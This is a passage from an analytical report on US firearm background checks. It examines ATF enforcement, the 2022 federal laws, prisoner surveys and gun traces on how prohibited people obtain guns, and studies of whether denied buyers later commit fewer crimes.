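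However, investigating people who failed to get a gun leaves less time for investigating people who have one. ATF cases led to the indictment of 7,572 defendants in fiscal 2025, and the people ATF recommended for prosecution had an average of 1.36 earlier felony convictions. Police also learn from a denial that a particular prohibited person is looking for a gun, and prosecution might reduce this information, because if people come to fear arrest at the counter, some will go straight to a private seller and leave no trace. Nobody has measured the deterrent effect of prosecuting these cases. Still, the case for pursuing people with violent records or several denials seems strong, since they pose the most danger and are the easiest to convict.

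Sending a warning letter would be a cheaper response to a denial. GAO recommended that ATF review how its field offices used these letters. ATF found that most offices sent them case by case. It considered making the letters standard but decided that the costs outweighed the likely benefits. Since 2019 it has instead given state fusion centres, which pool intelligence for police forces, the names of refused buyers whom its field offices are not investigating.

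In March 2022, Congress passed the NICS Denial Notification Act, which requires the FBI to tell state, local or tribal police within 24 hours when it refuses a buyer. The FBI began sending these notices that September and sent them for 124,412 checks in 2023. Police do not have to act on a notice, and the FBI does not ask them to. The FBI's annual report counts the notices but not the arrests or visits that followed, which would better show whether the law works.

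### The 2022 Act and enforcement since

A better-known law, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, followed in June 2022, a month after an 18-year-old killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. It introduced the extra inquiries and longer time limit for buyers under 21, and the wider definition of a dealer. It also made straw purchasing a separate federal crime and extended the domestic-violence ban to people convicted of assaulting a dating partner, though most of those with a single conviction regain their gun rights after five years.

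The inquiries about young buyers have produced the clearest results. By 18 December 2023 they had led to 500 denials that the ordinary check would have missed, according to the Boerne Star (2025), a Texas newspaper. That is a tiny fraction of the FBI's denials. In one case the newspaper describes, a sheriff's office answered an inquiry with a report linking the buyer to a rape, and the FBI then obtained court papers showing that he had been convicted of it. A felony conviction is a basic bar for buyers of any age, but the normal search had not found this one. The FBI does not routinely make the same inquiries about older buyers, so similar gaps in their records presumably go unnoticed.

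In the 500th case, a state police officer supplied records showing that the buyer used or was addicted to drugs. Such refusals may become rarer under ATF's narrower definition. According to NSSF, the FBI told dealers in early 2026 that it was changing its procedures to match, but its lawyers were still working out the details.

Another part of the Act took more than four years to implement. Dealers could not use NICS to check their own staff, although an employee who handles guns can steal them or sell them illegally. The Department of Justice's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022* (2024) proposed rules to allow such checks, and dealers have been able to run them since 27 November 2026, as PolicyRisk's *ATF Seeks Comments on Paperwork for Background-Check Appeals* notes. The checks are voluntary, and the employee has to agree in writing.

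Federal pressure on dealers has eased. In 2021 the Biden administration adopted a "zero tolerance" policy of revoking licences for certain serious violations, which the Trump administration has dropped. The Outdoor Wire's *ATF ‘Zero-Tolerance’ Report Shows Imperative of Trump’s Decision to Ditch Policy* (2025), which gives the gun industry's view, supports that decision. Inspections led to 195 revocations in fiscal 2024 and 89 in fiscal 2025, although the old policy still applied in the first months of that year. Dealers do not seem to have become more careful, since the share of inspections that found no violations barely changed, from 53.7 to 54.3 per cent. But ATF responded to violations differently, and "warning conferences", at which its officials meet the dealer to discuss his violations, rose from 214 to 547. At the industry's trade show in January 2026, ATF's chief counsel told dealers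 that the bureau was not in the business of revoking licences.

Most dealers rarely see an inspector. ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections in fiscal 2025, when there were 127,739 active licences, including those of collectors and manufacturers. At that rate, the average licensee would be inspected about once every fifteen years.

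## Where prohibited people get their guns

Most people who carry a gun while committing a crime did not get it from a licensed dealer, so no dealer ever checked them for it. The best recent figures come from Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, who analysed interviews with 24,848 state and federal prisoners in 2016. About a fifth of all prisoners, or some 287,000 people, had a gun with them during the offence that put them in prison. Those who also gave its source answered as follows:

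- 43 per cent got it on the street or the underground market, for example from a drug dealer or someone who handles stolen goods;
- 25 per cent bought, borrowed or received it from a relative or friend;
- 10 per cent bought it at a shop, pawnshop, flea market or gun show;
- 6 per cent stole it;
- 17 per cent got it some other way, such as finding it at the scene of the crime.

Gun shows, which feature heavily in political arguments about background checks, supplied less than 1 per cent of the armed prisoners' guns. Licensed dealers supplied 8 per cent, and 7 per cent of the armed prisoners had bought from a dealer in their own name. Almost as many recalled the dealer running a background check. So roughly one armed prisoner in fifteen had passed a check for the gun, either because he was eligible at the time or because the check failed to show that he was prohibited.

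These accounts come from people who were caught, and some had reason to lie. A prisoner whose cousin bought the gun for him may prefer to say he got it on the street. Three in ten prisoners selected for the survey did not take part, and more than one in ten of those who admitted having a gun gave no usable answer about its source.

The source also varies with the crime. Among prisoners serving time for homicide, 43.5 per cent had a gun and 5.9 per cent had one from a retail source, so about one in seven armed killers got the gun at retail. Among armed robbers, the figure is about one in 24. A likely reason is that many killers had no felony record and could buy a gun from a shop like anyone else, which fits the Illinois arrest data in Cook, Ludwig and Braga's study.

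### Prisoners who could not have passed a check

The 2016 figures do not separate prohibited people from the rest. Vittes, Vernick and Webster (2012) did so in *Legal status and source of offenders' firearms*, using the 2004 round of the same survey. In 13 states whose own laws added little to the federal list of prohibited people, they found 253 prisoners who had used a gun in their offence and whose history was clear enough to classify. Of these, 102 were already prohibited when they committed the crime.

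Only four of the 102 people in the prohibited group (3.9 per cent) had got the gun from a licensed dealer, compared with 30 of the 151 others (19.9 per cent). Vittes and colleagues presume that most or all of the four bought the gun before they became prohibited. The other 96.1 per cent of the prohibited group used a source that had no legal duty to run a check. Those sources include thieves, drug dealers and friends who knew they were arming a felon, so the figure is not the share who exploited a gap in the law.

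Four out of five prisoners who were eligible to buy from dealers also avoided them. They may not have wanted to leave a record that would lead police from the gun to its owner. Many prohibited offenders would therefore have gone elsewhere even if no dealer had ever checked anyone.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how much the law achieved by blocking dealer sales. Suppose that, without any restriction, prohibited offenders would have used dealers as often as eligible ones did. The 98 who went elsewhere would then have been about 80 per cent of a group of 122, and the other 24 would have bought from dealers. Only four did. The law cut the number of armed prohibited offenders by about a sixth if the missing 20 never got a gun, and not at all if they all found another source and are already among the 98. The survey cannot show where in that range the true effect lies, because it included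 only people who had got a gun and then committed a crime with it.

A sixth is probably too high even as an upper limit, since people with criminal records seem to have avoided gun shops even before the Brady Act. In 1991, when most states had no check, 17 per cent of armed state prisoners with earlier sentences had bought the gun at a retail outlet, compared with 33 per cent of first-time offenders. But the calculation covers only direct purchases. If the check also hindered people who buy guns from dealers to supply criminals, some of its effect would be on guns that prisoners said they had got on the street.

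### Before and after the Brady Act

*Firearm Use by Offenders* (Harlow 2001) gives the 1991 figures and compares surveys of state prisoners three years before the Act took effect and three years after. *Firearm Violence, 1993–2011* (Bureau of Justice Statistics 2013) adds figures for 2004. The table gives the percentage of armed state prisoners who named each source, with Alper and Glaze's figures in the last column.

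| Source of the gun | 1991 | 1997 | 2004 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, pawnshop, flea market or gun show | 21 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Family or friends | 34 | 40 | 37 | 26 |
| Street, black market or theft | 41 | 39 | 40 | 50 |
| Other | 5 | 7 | 11 | 17 |

The 2016 column is only roughly comparable with the others, because prisoners could name several sources that year. But the retail share did fall between 1991 and 1997, and the timing is consistent with the Brady Act having caused it.

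The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Survey of State Prison Inmates, 1991* gives a higher figure for that year, with 27 per cent of prisoners getting their handgun from a retail outlet. The interviewers were the same, but for this figure they asked every prisoner whether he had ever had a handgun and, if so, where he got the latest one. The answers therefore include people who were unarmed during their offence, some of whom had bought a pistol legally and left it at home. The 21 per cent figure covers guns of any kind that prisoners had with them during the crime. Comparing 27 per cent in 1991 with 14 per cent in 1997 makes the fall look almost twice as large as it was.

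There are good reasons not to credit the Act with the whole fall. Harlow warns that some of the prisoners interviewed in 1997 had acquired their guns, or entered prison, before the checks began. A search for criminal records should also mainly affect people who have them. Yet the retail share fell from 33 to 20 per cent among first-time offenders and from 17 to 11 per cent among repeat offenders, so the proportional drop was slightly larger among first-time offenders, who were less likely to fail a check. Some first-time offenders were prohibited for other reasons, such as drug use, but a database seldom detects those.

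The number of licensed gun dealers also fell in the same years, which would have affected both groups. In 1993 more than 280,000 people held federal dealers' licences, though most of them were not in business as dealers. The Clinton administration then tightened the application process, and Congress raised the price of a three-year licence from $30 to $200. By about 2000, roughly 100,000 licensees remained. With fewer small dealers selling from their homes, a smaller share of offenders would probably have bought from a dealer even without background checks.

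Even if the checks did cause the fall in the retail share, it could have happened whether the people they stopped got guns elsewhere or went without. In a hypothetical group of 100 armed offenders in 1991, 21 had bought their guns at a shop and 79 had not. If displacement is complete and seven of the shop buyers switch to another source, there are still 100 armed offenders and the retail share is 14 per cent. If the checks succeed completely and eight of the shop buyers go without a gun, 92 armed offenders remain, 13 of them with shop guns, and the retail share is again 14 per cent.

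The other rows of the table are weak evidence of what would-be shop buyers did instead. If they had dropped out, the shares of all the other sources should have grown in proportion, to about 37 per cent for family and friends and about 44 per cent for the street. Family and friends rose to 40 per cent, while the street fell to 39. That looks more like some people asking a relative for help than like people giving up. But many other things changed in six years, including the number of armed state prisoners, which rose from about 114,000 to 190,000. On those totals, more prisoners had shop guns in 1997 than in 1991, even though the share with shop guns had fallen by a third.

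### How guns leave the legal market

*Whose guns are stolen?* points out that almost every gun in the United States is first sold legally by a dealer to someone entitled to buy it. Many then reach people who could not have bought them legally because someone steals them. Estimates from the past two decades range from 200,000 to 500,000 stolen guns a year. Few offenders steal the gun they use, but many buy one that someone else has stolen. In a 1982 survey of prisoners in ten states, 32 per cent had stolen their latest handgun themselves, and 46 per cent believed that it had been stolen at some point.

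The other main route is the straw purchase, where the check works as designed and returns "proceed" because the person named on the form is eligible. Straw purchases are hard to count. In 2016, 11 per cent of armed prisoners said the gun had been a gift or someone had bought it for them, but many of the gifts would not have been straw purchases. Young offenders seem to use the method often. In an earlier survey of juvenile inmates, 32 per cent had at some time asked someone, usually a friend or relative, to buy them a gun from a shop.

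Gun traces are independent evidence of the same traffic, although they usually end at the first retail buyer. Cook and Braga (2001), in *Comprehensive Firearms Tracing*, analysed the 1999 traces from cities that submitted every gun linked to a crime. Police had seized most of these guns from people carrying or possessing them illegally. Of the handguns that ATF could trace, 32 per cent had first been sold within the previous three years. The share falls to 27 per cent after allowing for guns too old to trace. That is still high, given that a year's sales of new handguns added less than 3 per cent to the number in circulation.

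Where the records named both the first buyer and the person holding the gun, they were the same person for only 18 per cent of these newer handguns, and for 12 per cent of those connected with a homicide. About a quarter of all the crime guns had therefore gone from a dealer to a first buyer and on to somebody else in under three years. Some will have been stolen, and some offenders may have bought the gun themselves with false papers. Cook and Braga nevertheless think that many first buyers meant to pass the gun on, which would make dealers a more important source than prisoners' answers imply. A prisoner who bought a pistol from an acquaintance may not have known that a dealer had sold it a month before.

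Prohibited people in places with strict gun laws still get guns, but often from other states. Almost 90 per cent of the handguns that ATF traced for New York City, and all of those for Washington, D.C., had first been sold in another state, compared with an average of 38 per cent across all the cities covered. New York's newer handguns were even more likely than its older ones to come from elsewhere, so people had brought them fairly directly from shops in states with looser rules, rather than gradually over decades.

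### Handguns in Chicago

The Brady Act made it possible to see how this traffic changes when rules tighten in states with looser gun laws. Illinois already required a background check, so the Act changed nothing for its dealers, unlike those in the 32 "Brady states". If guns from those states became scarcer in Chicago, the cause would have to be a change in the trade between states. Cook and Braga sorted the handguns that Chicago police recovered between 1996 and 1999 by where and when a dealer first sold them.

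| Where first sold | Sold before 1994 | Sold in 1994 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Brady states | 32.5% | 16.0% |
| Other states | 13.5% | 15.7% |
| Number of handguns | 14,862 | 11,571 |

The share of guns from the Brady states halved. Illinois accounted for nearly all of the difference, and the share from other states that already had checks rose a little. Among guns sold before 1994, police recovered 60 from Brady states and 25 from the other states for every 100 from Illinois. Among guns sold later, they recovered 23 from each group for every 100 from Illinois. Relative to Illinois, the supply from the Brady states fell by about three-fifths, and the supply from the other states hardly changed. Most of the guns no longer supplied by Brady states would have come from the South, particularly Mississippi.

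The age of the guns could produce a similar pattern. Those in the right-hand column were less than six years old when police recovered them, while those in the left-hand column were at least two years old and sometimes far older. Older guns have had more time to change hands and cross state lines, so more of them would probably come from far away even if Congress had done nothing. Across all the cities in the 1999 data, 38 per cent of traced handguns came from out of state, compared with 26 per cent of the newer ones. In Chicago the out-of-state share was 46 per cent for guns sold before 1994 and 32 per cent for those sold later, a similar proportional drop.

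Age probably explains only a small part of the Chicago result, however. It should have reduced the share from every distant state, but the share from states that already had checks did not fall. Ageing would also have produced a gradual decline, but when Cook and Braga broke the figures down by year of sale, the share from the Brady states dropped abruptly for guns sold from 1994 onwards. And until 1999 ATF did not normally trace guns made before 1990, which kept many of the oldest ones out of the comparison. The main remaining doubt is that the other states are an imperfect match for the Brady states. They include Indiana, which is next to Chicago, and guns may travel from there differently than from Mississippi.

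The Act seems to have disrupted a trafficking route. A trafficker with a criminal record could no longer buy guns himself in Mississippi by lying on the form, and a hired buyer had to return for the gun after a waiting period. The traces don't show how much of the effect came from the check and how much from the waiting period, which ended in 1998. The reduction in the number of licensed dealers during the same years may also have contributed, if it was larger in the South.

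The table gives only percentages, so it doesn't show whether fewer guns reached Chicago. Suppose that, of 1,000 handguns in the old proportions, three-fifths of those from the Brady states were removed and not replaced. The supply would fall by a fifth, to about 800 guns, with 67 per cent from Illinois, 16 per cent from the Brady states and 17 per cent from elsewhere. That is close to the mix Cook and Braga found. But traffickers could have produced the same mix with no fall in supply by replacing every missing gun with one from a suburban Illinois shop or another state.

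Two other pieces of evidence favour replacement. The share of Chicago's homicides committed with guns hardly changed in the three years after the Act took effect. Cook and Braga infer that violent people's access to guns "was not much affected". This share is a crude measure of access, since the city already had many illegal guns and a killer needs only one. National comparisons of homicide, which cover far more deaths, found no clear difference between the two groups of states.

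According to the University of Chicago, a 2017 report on traced guns found that Illinois dealers had sold only two in five of the guns that Chicago police recovered from crimes. Most came from other states, which had not been true even before 1994. The comparison is loose because the later count was not limited to recently sold handguns. But by then dealers in every state had been checking handgun buyers for more than twenty years, and traffickers were still bringing many guns into the city. Either they had adapted to the checks or the end of the waiting period had made trafficking easier again.

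Nobody has repeated the Chicago analysis nationally. Congress has limited the release of trace records since the early 2000s. According to *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023), this has ruled out detailed trace research except at the local level.

### What an illegal gun costs

Displacement can be complete only if the people whom dealers refuse can easily buy guns elsewhere. Research on illegal markets in Chicago suggests that many of them can't. Cook, Ludwig, Venkatesh and Braga (2007), in *Underground Gun Markets*, combined police and survey data with interviews of gang members, thieves, prostitutes, gun dealers, police officers and teenagers. They found a "thin" market, with so few buyers and sellers that they had trouble finding each other. Buyers paid well above shop prices, often for poor-quality guns they couldn't safely test. Some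 hired a broker, who typically charged $30 to $50 to arrange a purchase, and 30 to 40 per cent of the deals brokers attempted fell through.

Drugs were far easier to buy than guns in the same neighbourhoods. A drug user comes back every few days, so a dealer can build a trade and a reputation. A gun buyer may want only one or two guns in several years, and each sale exposes the seller to a stranger who might be working for the police.

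Chicago is a favourable case for this argument because the city had banned most residents from acquiring handguns since 1982, and fewer of its homes contained a gun that a burglar or relative could take. Prisoners surveyed elsewhere have often reported paying low prices for guns, which Cook and Braga treat as a sign that many were stolen. A refused buyer presumably has less trouble getting a gun in a Mississippi town where half the neighbours own guns than on the South Side of Chicago.

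Whom the buyer knows also matters. In the autumn of 2013, interviewers spoke to 99 men awaiting trial in Chicago's Cook County Jail. According to Cook's *Observations on Underground Gun Markets* (2015), the sheriff's office picked inmates for their involvement with guns and gangs, most had long records, and the interviewers guaranteed them anonymity. The inmates had rarely bought from a shop, and few had stolen the gun themselves. The full study, *Sources of Guns to Dangerous People* (Cook, Parker and Pollack, 2015), reports that they got most of their guns from people they already knew. They had bought or traded for only about 60 per cent of their guns. The rest were mostly guns they shared with others or were holding for someone.

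These men kept to people they trusted because they feared that a stranger might be an undercover officer or an informer, or might sell them a "dirty" gun that had been fired in another crime, for which they could then be blamed. Policing therefore made illegal guns harder to get even where it caught nobody. It did not keep guns from this group, because its members knew trusted people who could supply them.

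People refused at a gun shop may not find a gun elsewhere as readily as the men in the jail did. Someone with gang connections and a long record has little reason to fill in a federal form. The people who do try to buy from a shop include some who think an old conviction no longer counts and others who don't know anyone who sells guns. How often refused buyers find a gun elsewhere is unknown, because researchers have interviewed armed offenders much more often than people whom a dealer turned away.

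Delay might matter too. Later research by Cook, Harold Pollack and a colleague named White found that offenders often get a gun only days before they use it in a crime, the University of Chicago reports. Pollack concludes that the authorities can't find every illegal gun in the country but could interfere with the transactions that put guns into dangerous hands. If offenders hold each gun briefly and replace it often, even a modest obstacle would affect them many times. A short interval doesn't mean that they had planned the crime, though. Only about a fifth of the armed prisoners in the 2016 survey had got the gun to use in that offence. The others already had one when the occasion arose, or had picked one up for another reason, such as protection.

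### Unchecked sales and home-made guns

Private sales are also common among ordinary gun owners. A mid-1990s survey cited by Cook and Braga implies that 30 to 40 per cent of all guns changed hands without a licensed dealer. The 2015 estimate was lower, with 22 per cent of recent acquisitions involving no background check. But the two figures measure different things, since some private sales do involve a check, either because state law requires it or because the parties choose to go to a dealer. It is unclear how much of the difference is a real decline.

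Both figures are far below the share for offenders, more than nine in ten of whom did not report a check. The legal private market still matters to offenders, because an honest owner who sells a pistol through an advertisement, without asking questions, may supply a felon directly or supply the man who later sells to one. But many of the transfers that armed prisoners describe are already crimes for the seller. A drug dealer who trades in guns, or a brother who supplies one despite knowing about the conviction, would be breaking the law even if it didn't require a check.

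Prohibited people could also make their own guns from kits. Companies sold kits with an unfinished frame or receiver, the part that federal law treats as the gun itself, and the customer completed it with ordinary tools. Because the part was unfinished, the companies took the view that they were not selling firearms, and for years they shipped kits without serial numbers and without checking who was buying. Police submitted fewer than 2,000 suspected home-made guns to ATF for tracing in 2016 and about 19,000 in 2021.

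That increase overstates the growth in their use, because police also got better at recognising and reporting them. They were still only a few per cent of all guns submitted in 2021. Researchers also cannot tell from the counts who made each gun, or whether its owner was a prohibited person who would otherwise have gone without. Since ATF cannot trace a gun that has no serial number, they know even less about how these weapons reach criminals than about how ordinary ones do. Untraceable guns were a problem before the kits, however. In the cities that kept good records in 1999, someone had removed the serial number from 9 per cent of the semi-automatic pistols that police recovered.

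In 2022 ATF adopted a rule that treats many of these kits as firearms, so sellers must have a licence, mark the parts and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The rule can cover companies that sell kits to the public, but it does little to stop someone who makes the frame himself on a 3D printer, because no one sells him the frame and he can buy the remaining parts without a check.

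## Whether people refused a gun committed fewer crimes

A few researchers have compared the later arrest records of refused buyers with those of similar people who got the gun. This measures harm directly and doesn't require knowing how many refused buyers found another source. Someone who fails the check and then buys a pistol from a friend stays in the refused group, so any later arrest counts against the policy.

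People refused a gun need to be compared with people who had similar criminal records but were allowed to buy one. Comparing them with ordinary gun buyers would be misleading, because people with criminal records are more likely to offend whether or not they get a gun. In *Effectiveness of Denial of Handgun Purchase by Violent Misdemeanants*, Wintemute, Wright and colleagues (2002) cite their own earlier research on people who legally bought handguns in California in 1977. Buyers with at least one misdemeanour conviction were 7.5 times as likely as those with no criminal history to face new charges over a follow-up of up to 15 years.

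### Felons and people with a felony arrest

Wright, Wintemute and Rivara (1999), in *Effectiveness of denial of handgun purchase*, compared people whom California had refused a handgun in 1977 because of a felony conviction with buyers who had been arrested for a felony but not convicted of one, and so could still pass the check. Over three years, the buyers' risk of a later gun offence was 1.21 times that of the refused felons (95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.36), and their risk of a violent offence was 1.24 times as high (1.11 to 1.39), after adjusting for the number of earlier weapon and violence charges. The refused felons' risk was therefore about 17 per cent lower for gun offences and 19 per cent lower for violent offences.

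The two groups differed in more than whether they got a gun. If people with convictions tend to be more committed offenders, the refused felons should have been the riskier group, and the true benefit of refusal is larger than these figures. But some of the felons may have been years past their last crime. Age could also matter a great deal. In later research by Wintemute and colleagues, people in their early thirties had about half the arrest risk of people in their early twenties.

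### Violent misdemeanants before and after 1991

A change in California law allowed a much closer comparison. From 1991 the state refused handguns to anyone convicted in the previous ten years of certain violent misdemeanours, such as assault, battery or brandishing a firearm. An applicant with a recent assault conviction could therefore buy a handgun in 1990 but not in 1991. The buyers and the people refused differed mainly in when they applied, whereas in the earlier study they differed mainly in their court verdicts.

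Wintemute and colleagues followed 986 people aged 21 to 34 whom the state refused in 1991 under the new rule. They compared them with 787 people of the same ages who had bought a handgun in 1989 or 1990, before the rule barred people with their convictions. They left out 90 people who had bought a handgun in the earlier period and then failed a check in 1991, after finding that including them barely changed the results. They published the main results in *Subsequent criminal activity among violent misdemeanants who seek to purchase handguns* (2001). The table adds figures from the longer report. Its last column gives hazard ratios, which compare the two groups' arrest rates after adjusting for age, sex and earlier convictions.

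| Arrests over three years | Refused | Bought | Buyers' hazard relative to refused (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one for a gun or violent crime | 20.1% | 23.9% | 1.29 (1.04–1.60) |
| At least one for any other crime | 22.8% | 21.3% | 0.96 (0.78–1.19) |
| All arrests for gun or violent crimes, per 100 people per year | 9.5 | 10.6 | 1.12 (0.93–1.35) |
| All arrests for other crimes, per 100 people per year | 12.8 | 11.8 | 0.96 (0.81–1.14) |

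The second row helps test explanations for the first. If the refused group had simply been more law-abiding, or the police less active after 1991, arrests for theft and drunk driving should have been lower too. Being refused might also frighten a buyer into behaving better, because he learns that the state knows his record, but that fear should have reduced stealing as well as assault. Reduced access to guns fits the pattern better.

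The difference between the two rows could be due to chance. Their intervals overlap, and a rough test puts the difference between the ratios on the border of statistical significance. California's records also did not reliably show whether a violent crime involved a gun, so the researchers could not check whether the reduction was in gun crimes or other violence. When they counted every arrest instead of only the first, the ratio fell to 1.12, with an interval that includes no effect. They suggest that refusal may have less effect as time passes, and less effect on people who have already been arrested again.

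Paul Blackman objected that crime trends could explain the result. Violent crime in California rose by about 9 per cent in the three years after the approved purchases and fell by 7 per cent in the three years after the refusals. The researchers replied that the level of crime matters more than its direction, and they seem to be right. The state's violent crime rate was higher in each of the first two years after the refusals than in the corresponding years after the purchases, which should have made the refused group look worse. Losing track of people is not an obvious explanation either, since the gap between buyers and refused people was wider among the 119 whom the researchers could not confirm as still living in California.

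It is harder to rule out that the people who applied in 1991 differed from earlier applicants. The state refused 1,099 people under 35 that year for a violent misdemeanour, about two and a half times the yearly average for the previous two years, when the researchers found only 877 such buyers in total. Part of the increase reflected a general rise in checks. California ran 163,140 in the first four months of 1991, a pace nearly 50 per cent above that of 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gun Law Blocking Sales at Record Rate, Author Says* (1991).

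That leaves much of the rise unexplained. The extra applicants may have been people willing to ignore a well-publicised ban, who were probably more dangerous than the earlier buyers. In that case the study understates the effect of refusal. But it overstates the effect if they were people with one old conviction who wanted protection as crime rose, since they were probably less dangerous. Adjusting for age and convictions would remove only part of such a difference. Wintemute and colleagues advise caution with any ratio below 1.5, because an unmeasured factor could produce a ratio that small.

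### Federal denials without a comparison group

The California comparison is hard to repeat nationally because the FBI has to destroy the records of approved buyers. In *Recidivism of Denied Prospective Firearm Purchasers*, Tien, Cahn and colleagues (2008) instead counted the arrests of 66,115 people in the five years before and after the FBI refused them a gun in 1999 on criminal grounds. Arrests of all kinds fell by 7.8 per cent, from 47,950 to 44,229, while arrests for firearm offences rose by 80.5 per cent, from 1,160 to 2,094.

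The overall fall is misleading, as Tien and colleagues recognised. The researchers included only people who had a criminal record by the day of the refusal, which inflated the number of arrests in the earlier period. People also tend to commit fewer crimes as they age. The estimate depends heavily on whether the statistical model adjusts for age and earlier arrests. With both adjustments, the risk of arrest was 28.3 per cent higher after the refusal than before, but with neither it was 30.3 per cent lower.

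Even if 28.3 per cent is right, it does not conflict with the California results. Whether refusal prevented crime depends on what these people would have done with the gun, which cannot be determined from their earlier arrests. If their risk would have risen by 50 per cent had the dealer sold to them, refusal prevented crime even though arrests went up. If it would have risen by 28 per cent anyway, refusal achieved nothing. A rise is plausible in either case, because some people try to buy a gun when a feud or a criminal venture is already under way. Part of the increase in firearm arrests may also come from a change in legal status, since a man convicted of a felony in 1997 could have owned a gun lawfully in 1995 but not in 2001.

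Tien and colleagues agree that refusal did not cause the increase. They call their study "win-win" because they would take fewer arrests as evidence that refusals work directly, and more arrests as evidence of the value of prosecuting refused buyers. Since they would count either result in the policy's favour, the study does not test the policy.

The federal data are better evidence that the checks identify people at high risk of offending. Police arrested 30 per cent of the group within five years. In a conference paper on people refused in 2002, Mueller, Frandsen and Karberg report that 35.9 per cent committed another disqualifying offence within four years. Their figure is higher than Tien's 30 per cent even though it covers a shorter period and fewer kinds of offence, possibly because they could analyse only 49 per cent of that year's federal denials.

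### People barred for mental illness or domestic violence

In 2007, Connecticut began sending NICS the names of people barred from having guns on mental health grounds. Federal law already barred them, but background checks could now identify them. *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* (Swanson, McGinty and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 23,292 adults whom hospitals had treated for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression. Among those without a disqualifying criminal record, the yearly risk of violent crime fell by 53 per cent for people barred on mental health grounds, and by 34 per cent for patients who had entered hospital voluntarily and could still buy guns. The researchers credit the difference to the reporting and estimate that it prevented 14 violent crimes a year among 1,118 barred people.

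The article also gives a fall in the barred group's risk from 6.7 to 3.9 per cent, a drop of only 42 per cent, but the 3.9 is probably a misprint for about 3.1. If the barred group's risk had fallen by 34 per cent, like the other patients', it would have ended at 4.4 per cent. The difference between 4.4 and 3.1 per cent is roughly 14 crimes a year among 1,118 people.

The background check probably did not cause all of this difference. Swanson and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the mental health records in NICS have never led to a denial. If that holds for Connecticut, dealers refused at most about 11 of the 1,118 people, and 11 people are unlikely to account for 14 violent crimes a year. Some others may have stayed away from dealers because they expected to fail the check. But the barred group also started at a higher risk, often after a crisis severe enough for a court to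 commit them, so its risk had more room to fall as people recovered.

The same study found no benefit for patients with disqualifying criminal records, who were more likely than other patients to commit further violence. NICS presumably held most of those criminal records already, so the 2007 change would have made little difference to this group, and the result need not contradict the California studies. Swanson and colleagues conclude that people willing to break the law can get guns from plenty of other suppliers.

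Evidence from Florida supports them on that point. Duke Health's *Study of 81,000 Adults Examines Mental Illness, Gun Violence and Suicide* describes research on 81,704 people with the same three diagnoses in two counties, 254 of whom killed themselves over ten years. According to *Gun Violence, Mental Illness, and Laws that Prohibit Gun Possession* (2016), 62 per cent of the arrests for violent gun crime involved people already barred from having a gun, compared with 28 per cent of the gun suicides. The ban failed in those cases, but these figures, like the surveys of prisoners, leave out anyone it stopped. The ban also didn't cover most of the people who shot themselves, since 72 per cent of them were legally entitled to have a gun.

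The best evidence on domestic violence comes from deaths across whole populations. In 1996 Congress barred people convicted of a domestic-violence misdemeanour from having guns, but courts disagreed for years about whether the ban covered someone convicted under a general assault law. Raissian (2016), in *Hold Your Fire*, used this disagreement to compare places where the ban covered more people with places where it covered fewer. She estimates that the ban reduced gun homicides of female partners by 17 per cent and gun homicides of boys by family members by 31 per cent, and she found no offsetting rise in killings by other means.

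That last finding is evidence that people did not simply switch to other weapons. However, the law also made it a crime for these people to keep guns they already owned, so we cannot credit the whole reduction to background checks. Raissian also found a 24 per cent fall in gun homicides of parents and siblings, whom the law was not designed to protect. An abuser without a gun is less dangerous to everyone at home, but something else could also have been reducing family killings in the same places. She reports that the results of some of her statistical tests are a reason for caution.

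A wider ban like California's may also protect partners. States that deny guns to people convicted of any violent misdemeanour have 23 per cent fewer intimate partner homicides, according to Michigan State University's *Broader gun restrictions lead to fewer intimate partner homicides* (2018). This evidence is weaker than Raissian's because the researchers had to replace the original study after a retraction, and states that pass such laws may differ in other ways.

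### Arrests avoided per 1,000 denials

The misdemeanant study allows a rough estimate of the effect of refusal, assuming its hazard ratios measure only that effect. Of 1,000 people refused, 201 were arrested for a gun or violent crime within three years and 799 were not. If they had bought guns and their hazard had been 1.29 times as high, the share not arrested would have been 0.799 raised to the power 1.29, or 74.9 per cent. By this estimate, refusal reduced the number of people arrested by about 50 per 1,000, with a confidence interval of 7 to 100.

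Counting every arrest measures harm better, but gives a smaller number. Refused people had 9.5 such arrests per 100 people per year, so the number avoided per 1,000 people over three years is 1,000 × 0.095 × 3 × (1.12 − 1), or about 34. The interval runs from 100 fewer arrests to 20 more. The 1999 study's ratio of 1.24 for violent offences would give 40 to 50 per 1,000 if the refused felons had the same underlying risk as the misdemeanants.

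These figures are probably too high for a typical denial today. According to *Denial of Handgun Purchase* (Wintemute, Wright and colleagues, 1999), the Californians were all under 35 and made up little more than a quarter of the 3,589 people the state refused in 1991. The people in Tien's national group were nearly 40 on average, three-quarters of them wanted a rifle or shotgun, and police arrested them at about half the Californians' yearly rate. If we halve the underlying risk and assume that one denial in ten is a mistake that prevents nothing, the estimate falls to roughly 15 to 25 per 1,000, depending on whether we count arrests or people arrested.

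The number of crimes avoided would be higher than this estimate because many crimes never lead to an arrest. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from deterring prohibited people who never tried to buy a gun because they expected to fail. On the other hand, displacement to other sources of guns may be greater outside California. From 1991, the state required most private sales to go through a dealer, although few buyers and sellers seem to have complied.

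On these figures, at least 950 of every 1,000 refusals make no difference to whether police arrest the person for a gun or violent crime within three years. Most of those people would not have been arrested for such a crime even with the gun, and others were arrested for one despite being refused. The arrests avoided would include simple assaults and illegal carrying as well as shootings. Killings are a small part of the total, so Wintemute and colleagues argue that even a real reduction among refused buyers would have been too small to detect in state homicide rates. A projection by the economists Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook supports their argument.

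## Whether violence fell where the checks were new

If background checks prevented many killings, gun homicide should have fallen more after February 1994 in the 32 states where the Brady Act introduced them than in places that already had them. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared the two groups using national death records and found no clear difference in homicide. It also found fewer gun suicides among older people, which Ludwig and Cook linked more to the waiting period than to the check.

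### How the comparison worked

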